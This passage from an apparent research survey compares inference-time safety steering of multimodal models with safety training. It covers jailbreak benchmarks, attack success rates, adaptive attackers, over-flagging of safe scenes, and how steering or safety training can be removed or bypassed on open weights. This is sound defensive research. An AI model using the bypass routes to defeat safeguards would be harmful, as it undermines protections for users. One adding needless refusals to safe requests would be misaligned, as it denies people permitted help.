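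Qwen3.5-2B showed a typical gap between ranking scenes by danger and labelling them correctly. It gave the dangerous scene the higher score in 88.0% of 600 chat pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. For 150 of the pairs, Barrios and Barrios also collected ordinary answers and had three other models judge whether each one mentioned a risk. Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones, while LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for about a quarter of each. GPT-4o had a similar gap in the SafeCoDe tests, where it classified 73.23% of situations correctly as a judge but scored only 53.27% when it answered the requests itself.

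This is encouraging for steering, because even a small model that sees the picture has information the decoder could use. Turning that information into good warnings is harder. With the best possible single threshold, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B would each label about 79% of the chat scenes correctly. Barrios and Barrios also averaged the two models' scores and calibrated a threshold on labelled examples to miss about 10% of dangerous scenes. That threshold flagged about 35% of the safe chat scenes, and a decoder that added a warning each time would interrupt those harmless conversations.

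A score for the scene alone also cannot steer decoding, because it is the same for every possible next token and cancels out of the steering formula. The decoder needs some way to connect a dangerous scene with words that address the danger. SafeCoDe does this crudely, with a list of refusal phrases.

Newer commercial models are better at recognising these situations. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 88.4% of the chat scenes correctly, and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 74.2%. These figures come from asking for a label directly, so they do not measure how often the models warn a user who has asked about something else.

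A flaw in MSSBench makes such figures harder to interpret. Its safe chat pictures come from a standard photo collection, while its dangerous ones come from the web and tend to be larger. Barrios and Barrios found that labeling a picture dangerous whenever its longer side exceeds 640 pixels gives the right answer for 82.3% of the chat scenes. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly more accurate.

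A safety scorer trained or calibrated on MSSBench could learn this shortcut and fail on users' own photos. The two best small models apparently did not rely on the shortcut, since padding all the pictures to the same size barely changed how well they ranked the scenes. On a corrected set of 88 pairs, the size rule fell to 50% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%.

### Attackers who adapt

Ghosal and colleagues state that they tested Immune only on fixed datasets, not against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. SafeCoDe's low attack success rates, such as 0.4% on FigStep with LLaVA-1.6-7B, were also measured on published collections. The attacks' writers were trying to defeat the base model's safety training, and most had no reason to consider a second model that scores the output.

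Defences that perform well against fixed attacks have often done much worse against attacks adapted to them. The measured success rates for steering are therefore best read as results for attackers who do not know about it or do not adapt to it, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

### What the safety score leaves out

A safety score does not usually measure whether a description of a picture is true. If a model calls a red car blue, the mistake is harmless and probably would not change the score. Mañas and colleagues showed that steering can reduce invented objects in captions, but they used reward models trained for visual accuracy. Apparently no one has published a test of whether steering for safety makes false statements about pictures more or less common.

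Misreading a picture can also be a safety error when it changes the apparent risk. In their study of needless refusals, Li and colleagues found errors in about 35% of the picture descriptions that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini wrote, including a toy gun described as a real one. A safety scorer that made the same mistake would push the model to refuse, while mistaking a real gun for a toy would let a dangerous answer through.

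Harm can also build up over several turns of a conversation, when answers that are harmless individually add up to dangerous instructions. The steering formula can handle this in principle, because the prompt can include the whole conversation, but the scorer must be trained to judge the answers together. A safety budget that restarts with every answer, like the one in InferenceGuard, can also miss this buildup. With a budget of 10 per answer, five answers that each use 8 would all pass, for a total of 40. No published test of multimodal safety steering appears to cover multi-turn harm.

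Safety steering has apparently not been tested on sound, although a benchmark exists. *MCBench* (2026) combines a picture, an audio clip and a written utterance, and a model must use all three to decide whether the situation is safe. Much like MSSBench, it pairs safe and unsafe versions of each scenario. It tests the judgement a scorer would need, but not whether a decoder can use that judgement to produce a safer answer. Safety steering also appears to have no published test on video, where a danger may be visible for only a moment.

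The closest test for agents is the household half of MSSBench. The model sees a robot's view of a room and receives an instruction, such as to heat something in a microwave, which may have a knife inside in the dangerous version. On three of the four models, Immune changed the share of dangerous scenes handled correctly by less than four percentage points. On the fourth, Idefics-9B, that share rose from 2.91% to 46.11%, while the score on safe scenes fell from 97.62% to 83.33%. SafeCoDe handled between 35.56% and 72.22% of the dangerous scenes correctly, a larger improvement than in chat. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used about 90 dangerous scenes instead of the full 380.

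Some of the models' apparent skill on these scenes comes from the wording of the instructions, so a better score does not necessarily mean that a model is making better use of the picture. Barrios and Barrios found 150 pairs of household scenes in which the safe and dangerous versions have the same instruction, and all 14 models were close to chance at telling the safe scenes from the dangerous ones. When the instructions differed, ten of the models ranked the scenes better from the text alone than from the text and picture together.

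The household test also ends with a written response, which no robot carries out. Each action an agent takes can change its surroundings, so a scorer would have to predict the action's consequences as well as judge the words that describe it. A command to delete a folder, for example, may be routine or disastrous depending on what the folder contains. No published study appears to have tested multimodal safety steering on an agent that carries out its own actions.

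## How does steering compare with training the model to be safe?

In the closest like-for-like test on a multimodal model, steering stopped more jailbreaks than safety training did, but the trained model was a weak baseline. In text-only tests against stronger safety training, the best steered model nearly matched the best trained one. Steering also needs extra time and memory for every answer, which training does not.

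### One target, two ways to reach it

For a given safety score and steering strength, RLHF and ideal steering have the same target distribution, the one the steering formula gives for whole responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that the problem can be solved separately for each prompt, because the objective is an average over prompts and the best way to answer one prompt does not depend on how the model answers another. A decoder that solved the problem for each prompt as it arrived would therefore do exactly as well as perfect training on all prompts together.

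In practice, safety training uses one set of weights for every prompt. It improves the average result over the prompts in the training data, and results on other prompts depend on how well the weights generalise. A new jailbreak can therefore elicit an answer that the trained model would not give to the same request in plain words. A steered decoder uses the reward model to score each new answer, however the request is worded.

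However, the scorer is usually a trained model too, so it also has to generalise. Steering moves the hard part from the model that writes the text to the model that scores it. This helps when harmful text is easy to recognise, as with instructions for building a bomb. It helps much less with an answer like "Yes, in butter", which is dangerous only because the photo in the prompt shows poisonous mushrooms.

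Training also has a theoretical advantage. Token-by-token decoders can only approximate the exact solution for whole responses. Reinforcement learning approximates it too, but it uses the scores of many finished responses to adjust how the model chooses early tokens, and it stores the result in the weights. In the earlier example with three openings, token-by-token steering mostly refuses, while a well-trained model could learn the exact solution, which often starts by complying but nearly always ends safely.

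### Immune against a model trained with DPO

Ghosal and colleagues compared steering with training on Qwen-VL, a multimodal model from 2023, using the text-based attacks in JailBreakV-28K. The trained model was a version of Qwen-VL that other researchers had fine-tuned with DPO on VLFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethics. For steering, they used that DPO model's implicit reward as the score. The trained and steered models were meant to share a base model and a set of preferences.

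The table shows attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4. The figures for each family of attacks are averages over the four kinds of picture.

| Version of Qwen-VL | Template | Persuasion | Logic | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.2% | 4.3% | 10.8% | 22.99% |
| DPO training | 40.4% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.07% |
| Steered with controlled decoding | 35.7% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 15.32% |
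| Steered with Transfer Q* | 26.7% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.10% |
| Steered with Immune | 17.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 8.58% |

The reported average attack success rates for the undefended and DPO models are about 0.9 points higher than their individual results imply. Recalculating from those results gives 22.1% and 17.1%, which shrinks controlled decoding's lead over DPO from 2.75 points to 1.8. Immune's lead remains large, and it would be larger if the average were weighted by the make-up of the benchmark, where templates account for about 92% of the text-based attacks. Attacks would then succeed about 48% of the time on the undefended model, 38% on the DPO model and 16% with Immune.

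A steered model can beat the trained model that supplies its score because a large enough weight on the implicit reward exaggerates the changes made by DPO training. A restriction such as Immune's shortlist of ten tokens can also alter the result. Retraining with a smaller β, the penalty weight in DPO, might have much the same effect as the large reward weight, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test that.

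They measured how far each model had moved from the original Qwen-VL on the 218 questions of MM-Vet. The KL divergence was 5.23 for Immune and 5.84 for the DPO model, so steering, which also stopped more attacks, changed ordinary answers slightly less. This is surprising because exaggerating the changes from DPO training can only increase the divergence at any given point in the text, so an exaggerated copy of the DPO model should be further from the base model than the DPO model is. The shortlist may explain the lower figure, or Immune's row may not use the implicit reward.

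The paper doesn't make clear whether Immune used the implicit reward. Ghosal and colleagues write that they used it in place of an external safety reward, but the only improvement they credit to it is the 2.75 points for controlled decoding. If Immune kept its usual safety reward model, its 8.58% reflects different preference data as well as a different method. The Transfer Q* result doesn't isolate the effect of steering either, because that method reweights the probabilities of a model that has already had preference training.

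The larger problem is that Immune was compared with a Qwen-VL model whose training wasn't aimed mainly at safety. Only one of the three ratings in VLFeedback concerns ethics, and DPO training on it lowered the average attack success rate by just five points. Training aimed at safety can do far more. For example, after fine-tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave very few unsafe responses to malicious questions paired with harmless pictures. Those questions were easier to refuse than jailbreaks, but the effect is large enough that a Qwen-VL with better safety training might well have beaten Immune.

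### Stronger training

The LARA experiments offer a fairer comparison, though only on text. Every method started from the same Llama-3.2-3B model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and learned from the same BeaverTails preferences. One model was trained with Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Another was trained with SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that builds the safety labels into the preference data. The best steered model used best-of-20 sampling with LARA's calibrated penalty on harm.

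Best-of-20 is competitive with SafeDPO but not with Safe RLHF, the strongest kind of safety training tested. When separate reward and cost models graded the responses, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, and best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. When GPT-4o-mini graded them, Safe RLHF was again the best, and best-of-20 was roughly level with SafeDPO. Best-of-20 also generates 20 responses for each one it returns, while the trained models generate one, so training's advantage is greater at equal compute per answer.

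The token-by-token decoders, which are closer to Immune, were less helpful than even the unsteered model when the reward and cost models graded them. This is a reason not to generalise from Immune's win over one DPO model, though it does not prove that Immune would lose to Safe RLHF on a multimodal model.

Recent safety training for multimodal models has also reached very low attack success rates. Yousaf and colleagues' fine-tuning cut LLaVA-CoT's rate to 1.7% on FigStep and a small version of JailBreakV-28K, while SafeThink cut the same model's rate to 2.04% on Hades. These results are hard to compare because the attacks differ and, in SafeThink's test, an attack succeeded if any of three responses was harmful. Nobody appears to have run the two methods on the same attacks with the same judge.

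Safety training may harm reasoning more than steering does. *Safety Tax* found that training made text models worse at reasoning, whereas steering with SafeThink barely changed accuracy on MathVista. Better training recipes may avoid this loss, and SafeThink may have larger side effects on questions that trigger its guard more often than MathVista's math questions do.

### Steering a model that has already had safety training

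Developers can use both methods together. Ji and colleagues steered both Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. The block search in the table compares 128 continuations at a time and gives each answer a harm budget. InferenceGuard adds a trained critic and a way to retry failed attempts.

| Model and decoder | Answers within budget | Average cost | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
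|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no steering | 29.47% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, block search | 58.89% | 0.64 | 8.29 | 39 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 91.04% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, no steering | 75.89% | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, block search | 97.36% | −2.94 | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard | 100% | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

Steering the untrained model kept 91.04% of answers within budget, compared with 75.89% for training alone. Training was clearly better on average cost, which measures harm. It made the typical answer much safer but left about a quarter of answers over the limit, while InferenceGuard, the steering method, worked directly on that limit. The within-budget measure also favours steering because the same cost model guided the decoder and graded the answers.

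Safety training made steering much more effective without increasing the time it took. Block search took 39 seconds per answer on both models, but it kept 97.36% of answers within the safety budget on the safety-trained Beaver, compared with 58.89% on Alpaca. Block search can only choose among continuations the model writes, and Beaver writes safe ones far more often.

A safety rate can be misleading on its own, as the ARGS results show. With a fixed penalty on harm, ARGS kept 75.8% of Alpaca's answers within budget, almost the same as training did. But the average reward fell to 3.21, compared with 5.83 for Beaver, and each answer took 111 seconds. Ji and colleagues explain that most ARGS answers were very short because the decoder was avoiding the safety limit. Several of the ARGS answers they published are barely grammatical.

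Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, studied the same dependence on safety training with a different kind of steering. Their method leaves the next-token probabilities alone and adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a response, and OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic content classifier, scores it for 13 kinds of harm. The highest of these scores is h.
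2. If h is below 0.1, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the method makes several copies of the prompt's embeddings X, adds a different small random change U_i to each, and has the model respond to every copy.
4. It estimates the direction in which harm increases, takes a small step the other way, and repeats the process up to ten times.

With N copies and noise of size μ, the estimated direction is

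g = (1/N) · sum over i of [h(X + μU_i) − h(X)] / μ · U_i

Each change gets a positive weight if it made the response more harmful and a negative weight if it made it less harmful. Eight copies were enough, even for models whose embeddings have thousands of dimensions. The changes are so small that the nearest tokens to the new embeddings are still the original ones, so the prompt's text does not change.

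Saglam and Kalogerias tested five text models on 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. Without the method, the classifier flagged between 17 and 278 responses per model. With it, the number fell to zero for four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had started at 218. For the smallest model, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it fell from 278 to 59. Gemma also needed 5.7 steps on average, while the others needed one or two. They conclude that the method "amplifies existing safety alignment; it does not fully substitute for it".

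The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the method keeps adjusting the prompt until the output passes the same classifier that grades the result. Gemma's failure fits the conclusion, but Gemma is only one model, and Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that its small embeddings may be the cause, rather than weak safety training. The comparison of Alpaca and Beaver is better evidence, because the two models are the same size and were run with the same decoder.

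### Time, memory and training costs

A model trained with DPO has the same number of weights as before, so it runs at its usual speed. A steered model also has to run a scorer. The table shows average times per answer, each measured over 100 prompts.

| Method | Base model | Without steering | With steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | LLaVA-1.5 | 3.52 s | 4.98 s | 1.41 |
| Immune | LLaVA-1.6 | 3.48 s | 4.93 s | 1.42 |
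| Immune | MiniGPT-4-13B | 24.56 s | 27.90 s | 1.14 |
| Immune | Qwen-VL | 1.91 s | 4.57 s | 2.39 |
| SafeThink | R1-Onevision | 7.62 s | 8.02 s | 1.05 |
| SafeThink | LlamaV-o1 | 8.21 s | 8.32 s | 1.01 |
| SafeThink | LLaVA-CoT | 8.68 s | 9.32 s | 1.07 |

Immune more than doubled the time on Qwen-VL, the model used in the comparison with DPO. It was faster than CoCA, which took 7.43 seconds on that model, but slower than AdaShield, which puts a warning in the prompt and took 2.01 seconds.

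SafeThink is faster than Immune because it scores each reasoning step once, while Immune scores ten candidates for every token. However, *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* measured these times on jailbreak prompts, where a successful defence often ends in a short refusal. The shorter output offsets some of the time the defence adds. Answers to harmless questions aren't shortened in this way, so the slowdown for ordinary users could be larger.

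SafeCoDe, the decoder that compares the picture with a noisy copy, took 1.15 to 1.24 times as long as ordinary decoding on Qwen3-VL-32B. Its call to a separate judge accounted for less than half of the total. The ratio would probably be higher on a smaller base model, because the judge takes about the same time whichever model it assists. Liu and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for batch processing but want lighter judges for strict real-time use.

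Slower methods can still be practical if they seldom run. The embedding method took 12.2 seconds for each prompt it adjusted on Llama-3.1-8B, but it adjusted only 218 of the 2,000 jailbreak prompts, so the average across all the prompts was about 1.3 seconds. Ordinary traffic should trigger it less often, though the moderation check still has to run on every response.

Whether training or steering takes less compute overall depends on how many answers the model will write. Suppose a training run would take 1,000 GPU-hours and steering adds 1.46 GPU-seconds to each answer, as Immune did on LLaVA-1.5. Steering would then use more compute than training after about 2.5 million answers. A popular service would soon write that many, though a research group might never do so.

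Steering often needs its own training. The LARA team trained its reward and cost models on two 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, the same hardware it used for SafeDPO, while Safe RLHF used four. CD-Q also needed trained value functions for reward and cost. To train InferenceGuard's critic, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses for each of 37,400 prompts, or 187,000 responses per base model. Part of SafeThink's appeal is that it avoids this work by using a ready-made guard such as Llama Guard 3.

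Steering also needs more memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, a billion parameters take 2 gigabytes, so a 7-billion-parameter base model needs 14 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter guard adds another 16 gigabytes, while InferenceGuard's 0.7-billion-parameter critic adds only 1.4. Steering with an implicit reward requires loading both the original model and the DPO model, which takes twice as much memory as running the DPO model alone.

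### Who can use each method

Developers who do not run the base model themselves can use only some of these safeguards, because the methods need different kinds of access.

| Safeguard | What it needs from the base model |
|---|---|
| Output filter, best-of-N | Finished responses |
| SafeThink | The reasoning text, and a way to continue from an edited version |
| Immune, SafeCoDe | Next-token probabilities during decoding |
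| InferenceGuard with critic | Internal states |
| Embedding method | The prompt's embeddings |
| RLHF, DPO | The weights |

Liu and colleagues point out that SafeCoDe cannot run on closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, because it needs the model's internal token scores. This restricts outside developers and researchers, but not the company that owns the model, which has every kind of access in the table. An outside developer can still use best-of-N on a closed model, but must pay for every discarded response.

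### Who can change or remove it

Steering is much easier to update than safety training. If a scorer misses a new kind of attack, its operator can replace the scorer, raise λ or tighten the threshold without changing the base model. Different products can also run the same weights with different settings, such as a stricter one for children. With LARA, changing the safety budget requires only a new search over calibration responses that the team has already collected and scored. Updating a safety-trained model requires another training run, and developers then have to check whether the new weights still perform well on other tasks.

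The same flexibility makes steering easy to remove. Steering is not part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without it using ordinary decoding software, and the developer cannot prevent this. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so getting around it takes some effort, such as further fine-tuning or a jailbreak.

That protection is not permanent either, and people can damage it unintentionally. When other developers trained Qwen2.5-VL to reason, producing R1-Onevision, the attack success rate on Hades more than tripled. SafeThink then brought the rate below its original level without changing the model's weights. An external safeguard can still work after later training weakens an internal one, if whoever runs the new model uses it.

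Users of a hosted service cannot switch off safety training or steering, since the company controls both the weights and the decoder. The two methods differ mainly in how quickly the company can change them and how much compute each answer takes. If the weights are open, the original developer can impose only safety training, because whoever runs the model controls the decoder.

Someone could in principle reverse a steering method to get more harmful answers. Saglam and Kalogerias tried this with their own method in early experiments and got no meaningfully harmful responses. They attribute this to the models' safety training, which seems to keep refusals stable under small changes to the prompt's embeddings. They did not test reversing other steering methods.

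### How filters differ from steering

Services can also add a filter that classifies the model's output and blocks it if it looks harmful, without influencing how the model writes. For example, OpenAI's Moderation API gives a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag based on an unpublished threshold. Services that use it can block a response or flag the user's account. Meta's Llama Guard, which SafeThink uses as a scorer, can work as a filter too.

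The two approaches can therefore share the same classifier and differ only in what happens after a bad score. In the earlier example of a harmful request, the base model would respond safely about 21% of the time. A perfect filter would block the other 79% of responses and show those users a stock notice. If the service instead generated new responses until one passed, it would need about five attempts on average, and every user would get a safe answer.

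Filtering with retries is a form of steering. It returns the base model's safe responses in their original proportions. If every response scores 0 or 1, the exact solution for whole responses approaches the same distribution as λ grows. Filtering becomes very slow when safe responses are rare. If only one response in a thousand is safe, it needs a thousand attempts on average, while a decoder that steers the opening words may need only one.

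A plain filter has several advantages over token-by-token steering. It leaves every answer that passes exactly as the model wrote it, whereas reweighting changed every answer in Einbinder and colleagues' tests. It needs one scorer call for a 100-token response, compared with 1,000 for ARGS with ten candidates per token. It also scores complete responses, which ordinary reward models assess far more accurately than fragments.

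A filter's errors are more disruptive, however. A false alarm blocks the whole answer, while a mistaken score in a steering decoder may only change the wording. A filter that waits for the finished text also delays the answer, and one that checks text as it appears has to judge fragments, just as a steering decoder does. Above all, a filter can only block an answer, not improve it. If a user at the edge of a cliff asks how to practise running, the filter cannot add a warning about the cliff. Steering could add one in principle, although SafeCoDe mostly pushes the model towards stock refusals.

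No AI company appears to have reported using a safety reward model to steer decoding in a deployed product, though companies do study the technique. Several of InferenceGuard's developers work at Huawei, and Mañas and colleagues built their image-reading reward models partly at Meta.
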